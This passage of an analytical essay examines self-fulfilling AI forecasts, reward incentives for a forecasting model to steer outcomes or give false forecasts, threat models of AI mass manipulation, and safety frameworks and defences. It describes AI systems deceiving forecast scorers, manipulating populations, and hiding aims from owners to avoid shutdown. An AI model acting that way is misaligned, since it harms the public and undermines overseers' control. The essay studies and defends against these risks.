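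One remedy is to prevent a forecast's influence from affecting its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for "oracles", AIs that can act only by answering questions. They assumed, as a worst case, that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and will manipulate its users if it gains by doing so. In their design, the system hides a small, random share of the oracle's answers from everyone and later scores them automatically. The oracle gets no reward for the answers that people read, so its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody sees its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts, because what happens when people read an answer no longer affects the reward.

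The forecasts that people do read may then be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company made 7.8 when people saw that forecast. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

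The oracle also learns slowly. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns only from that one, and its users have to manage without it. They mustn't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. That would be hard to prevent if millions of people used similar AIs.

For warnings, people need a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of future risks should be self-negating, as a flood warning is when the town evacuates. In this design, answers are hidden only in the model the AI uses to plan, so the AI forecasts what would happen if nobody published its answer. Users always get an answer, but because no forecast is actually hidden, they can't use hidden forecasts to check the AI's assumptions.

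An AI with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Suppose the bank's customers are nervous, and the chance of a run without any forecast is 70%. An oracle scored only on hidden answers would forecast 70%. Publishing that forecast would cause a panic and raise the chance to 98%, whereas publishing a forecast of 30% would have calmed the customers and lowered the chance to 30%.

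Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This prevents the oracle from writing a manipulative essay, but even a one-word answer can be self-fulfilling. For example, if the oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may rush to buy it and push up its price.

### Separate forecasts for each decision

Forecasts often affect outcomes by changing a decision. Boeken and colleagues give the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever a forecast says that many Covid cases are likely. If distancing always prevents the cases and doing nothing always allows them, no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works if the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision, but it could fail if the forecast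 also frightened people into staying at home.

Correct forecasts then exist, but the AI may still gain by giving false ones. Suppose a government can merge a failing bank with a healthy one, which gives savers an 80% chance of getting all their money back, or close it, which gives them a 2% chance. The government picks the option with the better forecast and scores the AI on what happens. If the AI is honest, the government chooses the merger and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the AI says the merger has a 1% chance, the government closes the bank and the expected error falls to 0.0196. Nobody finds out that the merger forecast was false, because the merger never happens.

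*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes removing this incentive by having forecasters compete, with each scored on its own result minus its rival's. Pushing the government towards a more predictable option reduces the unpredictable part of both forecasters' errors by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage. The remedy depends on the forecasters having similar knowledge. If one knows more, it could gain by pushing the government towards the option its rival understands least.

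Earlier remedies had larger drawbacks. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can get honest forecasts by sometimes choosing at random, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. The government would then occasionally have to close a bank it could have saved. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 to let the AI choose the action and reward it according to how well things turn out. This explicitly makes the AI steer, so the result depends on whether the reward reflects what people want.

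Boeken and colleagues also suggest scoring only the inaccuracy, (p − q)², and ignoring how predictable the event is. This is possible if the same situation happens twice independently. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two results, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then averages (p − q)². Because the method needs two results, it can't be used for a one-off event such as a financial crisis.

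### How developers train forecasters now

Developers have recently begun using reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast. The model tries many answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most of this training uses past events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned from its squared errors. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) showed a larger model only information from before each event. Training improved its squared-error score by 27%, and the trained model forecast better than a model seven times its size.

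A model trained to forecast past events isn't rewarded for influencing them, because they were over before it made its forecasts. Training on past events is probably the easiest remedy to apply, but the model can learn to cheat if information about the outcome leaks into what it reads. It also doesn't learn to account for the effects of its own forecasts, and the protection ends if developers later train it on events that those forecasts affected.

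Some developers already train models on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will peak at 84 or 85°F, and keeps about 500. A model searches the web and forecasts the answers at eight in the evening. The system scores the forecasts the next evening and uses the results to train the model. The model could in principle improve its scores by influencing the outcomes, because they are still open when it makes its forecasts. It has very little opportunity to do so, since the system just stores the forecasts for scoring, and no forecast can change the temperature in Dallas.

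Whether a model would benefit from influencing a large audience depends partly on how training compares its forecasts. According to Han and colleagues, Jeen and colleagues trained a forecasting model using Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model produces forecasts of 30% and 98% for the bank, and its developer publishes one of them. If the developer publishes 30%, the expected errors are 0.21 for that forecast and 0.67 for the other. If the developer publishes 98%, they are 0.02 for that forecast and 0.48 for the other. In both cases, the published forecast's expected error is lower by about 0.46. This comparison rewards forecasts that come true, but gives no extra reward for causing the more predictable outcome. Comparing scores across different questions would give that extra reward, because an error of 0.02 is a much better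 score than an error of 0.21.

Whether a model has reason to steer also depends on the period over which developers add up its scores. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model to maximise its total score over several forecast dates. It uses dated information and assumes that no outcomes leak, so the model can't gain by influencing events. But if a company used the same total for live forecasts that millions of people read, an early forecast that made people more predictable would improve the later scores, as in Krueger's experiments.

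Extreme forecasts alone would not show that a model had learned to influence people. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. Both problems can arise even when nobody reads the forecasts. They would do more harm if people did read them, since a merely overconfident model could cause a bank run by forecasting a 98% chance of one.

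## What this means for threat models of AI manipulation

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, how, and under what conditions. Warnings about AI manipulation often leave out the conditions, which matter because people's reactions would defeat some kinds of steering much more easily than others. The table gives the conditions for five threat models.

| Threat model | What must stay stable | How visible it is | How long people have to respond |
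|---|---|---|---|
| Secret long-range plan | People's responses to every step, for decades | Low, if each step looks ordinary | Years |
| Constant measurement and correction | Recent responses, until the next measurement | Low to outsiders | Months or years, but the operator keeps relearning |
| Trusted adviser | Trust in the adviser, and people's wish to do what others do | The forecast is public, but its purpose may not be | Hours in a panic, months for slower changes |
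| Mass personalised persuasion | Which arguments work, and people's willingness to listen | Low, since each person sees only their own conversation | Weeks, or no time at all just before a vote |
| Disruption | Very little | The damage is obvious, but its cause may not be | Often too little to prevent the first damage |

### A secret plan for decades

In this threat model, an AI or a government plans a long series of actions and carries them out whatever happens. If the plan has 20 necessary steps, and each has a 90% chance of producing the response the planner expects, the whole plan has about a 12% chance of working. Even that estimate is optimistic, because nobody can test the later steps on the society that the earlier ones will create.

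Few real planners would work this way, since they could follow the news and revise the plan without giving themselves away. A long-range plan is more plausible if its first step is hard to undo. A government that fills a court with young judges who serve for life can expect different rulings without forecasting thirty years of public opinion. But it needs power over the court, and everyone can see what it is doing.

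### Constant measurement and correction

Constant measurement is probably the most plausible way to influence behaviour for years, as long as the operator can observe that behaviour. A video platform can record within seconds what people watch, whereas a political party must rely on polls in the years between elections.

According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies can update the models behind advertising and social media feeds much more often than the largest language models, which are extremely expensive to train. This difference may not slow an operator down much, because the operator could leave the language model unchanged and retrain a small model that chooses between the language model's replies, like the one researchers used in the British persuasion experiments.

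In the experiments on Meta's platforms, however, changing people's feeds had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. An AI could therefore more plausibly steer what people watch and buy than their party loyalties.

### An adviser everyone trusts

If more than one forecast would come true once announced, as in the bank run example, a trusted forecaster can steer people by choosing which one to announce, without saying anything false. This is plausible for panics and for new products that are useful only if friends also use them, but much less plausible for elections.

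An adviser might have more influence through politicians. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, a podcast by Karpas (2026), discusses political campaigns' use of focus groups made up of simulated voters. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas she worries that politicians will learn what the public thinks from an AI and then reflect it back to the public. Suppose an AI wrongly tells every party that voters have lost interest in a planned railway. The parties stop mentioning it, newspapers stop asking about it, and voters do lose interest, so the AI has changed public opinion without talking to any voters. An ordinary poll would have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had paid for one. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas that parties should not use simulated groups for high-risk decisions, such as whether to join an alliance.

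*Is social theory our doom?* argues that whoever uses a forecasting AI to control a society is also controlled by the AI. A president who steers the public with an AI's forecasts may depend on the same AI to learn how the public responded. This dependence would help a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, because its job would already include advising the president.

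### Persuading millions of people one at a time

Tailoring an AI's arguments to the individual makes them only slightly more persuasive, so an actor that wants to persuade a population gains more from reaching many people than from knowing each of them well. The patterns it relies on, such as people's tendency to be persuaded by a long list of factual claims, seem fairly stable, but they could weaken once most people have seen such arguments many times.

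State-linked propagandists already use AI. In 2025 Morgan Wack and colleagues published a study of a propaganda website with ties to Russia. After the site started using generative AI, it produced more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is good evidence that AI can make propaganda easier to produce, but it doesn't show that the site changed public opinion anywhere.

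The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, finds that such uses are real but not yet widespread. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used AI, they found little evidence that people had widely shared the content. AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media, although some of it may go unrecognised. The review suggests that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. A company with a popular assistant already reaches many people, and so does a government that can give such a company orders. They could therefore plausibly use mass persuasion to change the result of a close election, though the evidence doesn't suggest that they could choose a whole country's opinions.

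### Disruption without a destination

Breaking a pattern takes much less knowledge than steering people to a chosen state. Suppose a shock is equally likely to push each of ten regions towards or away from a policy, independently of the others. An actor that wants all ten to move towards the policy has about a 0.1% chance of success, while one that only wants the regions to disagree has a 99.8% chance.

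People's reactions can cause most of the disruption. In September 2021, British drivers emptied many petrol stations after hearing that a shortage of lorry drivers had closed a few of them, although the country had plenty of fuel. Nobody had to plan the panic or forecast how far it would spread. Disruption is the most plausible of the five threat models because it requires so little, but an actor that causes a panic can't easily choose how it ends. The government might respond with rationing, or with reforms that make the next panic less likely.

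Institutions can also reduce people's reason to panic. If the state guarantees bank deposits, customers who hear that others are withdrawing their money have much less reason to do the same, so a forecast of a run is less likely to cause one. No similar guarantee exists for trust in news or election results, and that trust may take much longer to recover.

### Human operators and misaligned AI

A government can back its persuasion with laws, money and police, and may stay in power even if people discover what it is doing. A misaligned AI starts with only the access that people have given it. It has to hide its aims from its owner as well as the public, and the owner may be able to read its conversations, retrain it or switch it off.

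A misaligned AI could still have a very large audience. If the model behind a popular assistant had an unintended aim, every copy might share it, whereas a human conspirator would have to recruit people and trust them to keep quiet.

Steering a population is useful mainly for aims that depend on the public, such as defeating a law. An AI whose only aim was to avoid being shut down might just have to persuade a few people at the company that runs it.

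### Relearning, access and rivals

People's reactions will not always defeat an operator who uses an AI to steer them, because the operator can relearn what works faster than people adapt. Suppose each message loses half its effect every 30 days as people get used to it. If the operator chooses a new message once a year, the old one will have lost nearly all its effect well before it is replaced. If the operator tests messages every day, each loses only about 2% of its effect between tests. The operator can also keep to modest interventions, which give people little reason to change their expectations. People's reactions alone will not stop such an operator, but the operator may run out of messages that work, and measuring their declining effect accurately would not restore it.

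Small gains in influence could add up to control of a society only if the AI kept its access and the operator faced no capable rival. Suppose an AI moves opinion by one point a month and has a 95% chance each month of keeping its access. Its chance of keeping access for two years is only 29%. Even if it keeps its access, a rival that undoes half of the accumulated shift every month would prevent the total from ever exceeding two points.

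The alarming view is harder to dismiss if an early gain protects the operator's access or weakens its rivals. A party that wins one close election with a platform's help might then appoint the officials who regulate the platform. Moving opinion by two points at the right moment could have a more lasting effect than moving it by ten points over a decade.

### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

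Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model develops them. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory.

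Google DeepMind argues against very costly measures to prevent the theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to be relatively slow and thinks society could defend itself. This assumes that people will adapt in time, which is reasonable for propaganda that works over years, but not for a panic or a campaign on the eve of an election.

The threshold covers misuse of a released or stolen model. A model that reaches it needs a safeguards review before external release but not before internal use, and Google DeepMind considers its existing controls sufficient against misuse by insiders. The threshold is therefore a weak check on a company that decides to steer its own users. The framework covers misaligned models separately, through thresholds for stealth and for AI research abilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, criticises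 the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its most serious risks (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It decided to handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's reasons in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds them unconvincing. OpenAI thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. A critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before a model's release.

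OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with new laws in California and Europe. It lists harmful manipulation as a severe risk, including election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other listed risks (cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control), but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. In August the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but the reason was cyber risk, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

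OpenAI has a good argument for monitoring, since monitoring could reveal campaigns that last for months and involve thousands of accounts. But a company that monitors its own product can't tell from conversations how people actually vote. It also has little reason to look for influence that benefits itself.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations as well as important decision-makers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to assess a model before putting it on the market and to keep monitoring it afterwards. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce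 discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 officials and developers discussed how information about real-world use could supplement tests before release.

The chapter applies to general-purpose models, not to AI systems as such, although developers should consider the software that others may build their models into. A social media feed run by an ordinary ranking algorithm is outside its scope, even if it reaches more people than any chatbot.

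### What the tests measure

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows what current tests can measure. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two thirds of them had one conversation of at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy or choose a risky investment. The rest read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers then measured changes in people's beliefs and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

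In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. On policy questions, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the instructions did not make it significantly better at changing beliefs or getting people to sign petitions. A company that looked only for manipulative tactics could therefore miss a model that persuades people without them. Results also varied by subject and country, and India usually differed from Britain and the United States, so success with one population is weak evidence about another.

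A test of individual persuasion can also miss an effect large enough to decide an election. If half of a country's 100 million voters use an assistant that wins over one in 200 (0.5%) of its users, the side it favours gains 250,000 votes. If Akbulut and colleagues had pooled all their participants, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.4 percentage points between one group that talked to the model and the group that read cards. Detecting a difference of half a point as reliably would have required roughly 157,000 people in each group.

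Conversely, a model could pass the manipulation threshold without being able to steer a society. It might be very persuasive in an experiment with paid participants but unable to get people's attention outside one, or rivals might cancel out its effects. King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the laboratory results don't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

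A test of population steering would have to follow people through months of repeated use, let them talk to one another, and include an opponent that responds. It would also have to measure whether the effects on different people add up in one direction. Researchers could do some of this with harmless goals, such as getting a town to recycle more, but they can't ethically try to swing a real election.

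### Defences that use people's reactions

Disclosure should help people react, depending on what it tells them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived. Such a label doesn't reveal what the persuader wants or what evidence it has left out. The example of the prosecutor and the judge suggests this information would be more useful. Companies could publish the instructions they give their assistants on political subjects, so that journalists and opponents could check them for bias on everyone else's behalf. Disclosure would not stop steering that people welcome, such as a central bank's inflation target.

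An independent auditor could detect steering that users don't notice if the platform kept a random group of them on a fixed version of its service. The auditor would compare that group's opinions with everyone else's. The comparison would miss some of the effect, because people in the group talk to friends who use the changed version. And if the fixed version already favoured one side as much as the changed version does, the auditor would find no difference.

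Independent forecasters can challenge a trusted adviser by publishing other forecasts that could also come true. They can also check whether outcomes keep differing from their forecasts in the same direction. Suppose an operator adds one percentage point to its side's vote share in each of 100 local elections, and independent forecasts typically miss by three points. Nobody could detect the shift in a single election, but across all 100, the average error would typically be within about 0.3 points of zero if nobody were steering, so an average of one point would stand out. This method fails if the forecasters rely on the operator's own AI or on polls taken after the shift, which would already reflect it. A national scandal that moved all 100 results would also look like steering.

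Limiting how many people one operator can reach works even if nobody detects the steering. If no assistant could reach more than a fifth of voters, one that shifted the margin by 2.6 points among its users would move the national margin by only about half a point. But some people couldn't use the assistant they prefer. The limit would also have to apply to all products built on the same model combined, since five assistants with different names could all lean the same way. It would do little against a panic that spreads from person to person, or against a government that controls every assistant its citizens can use.
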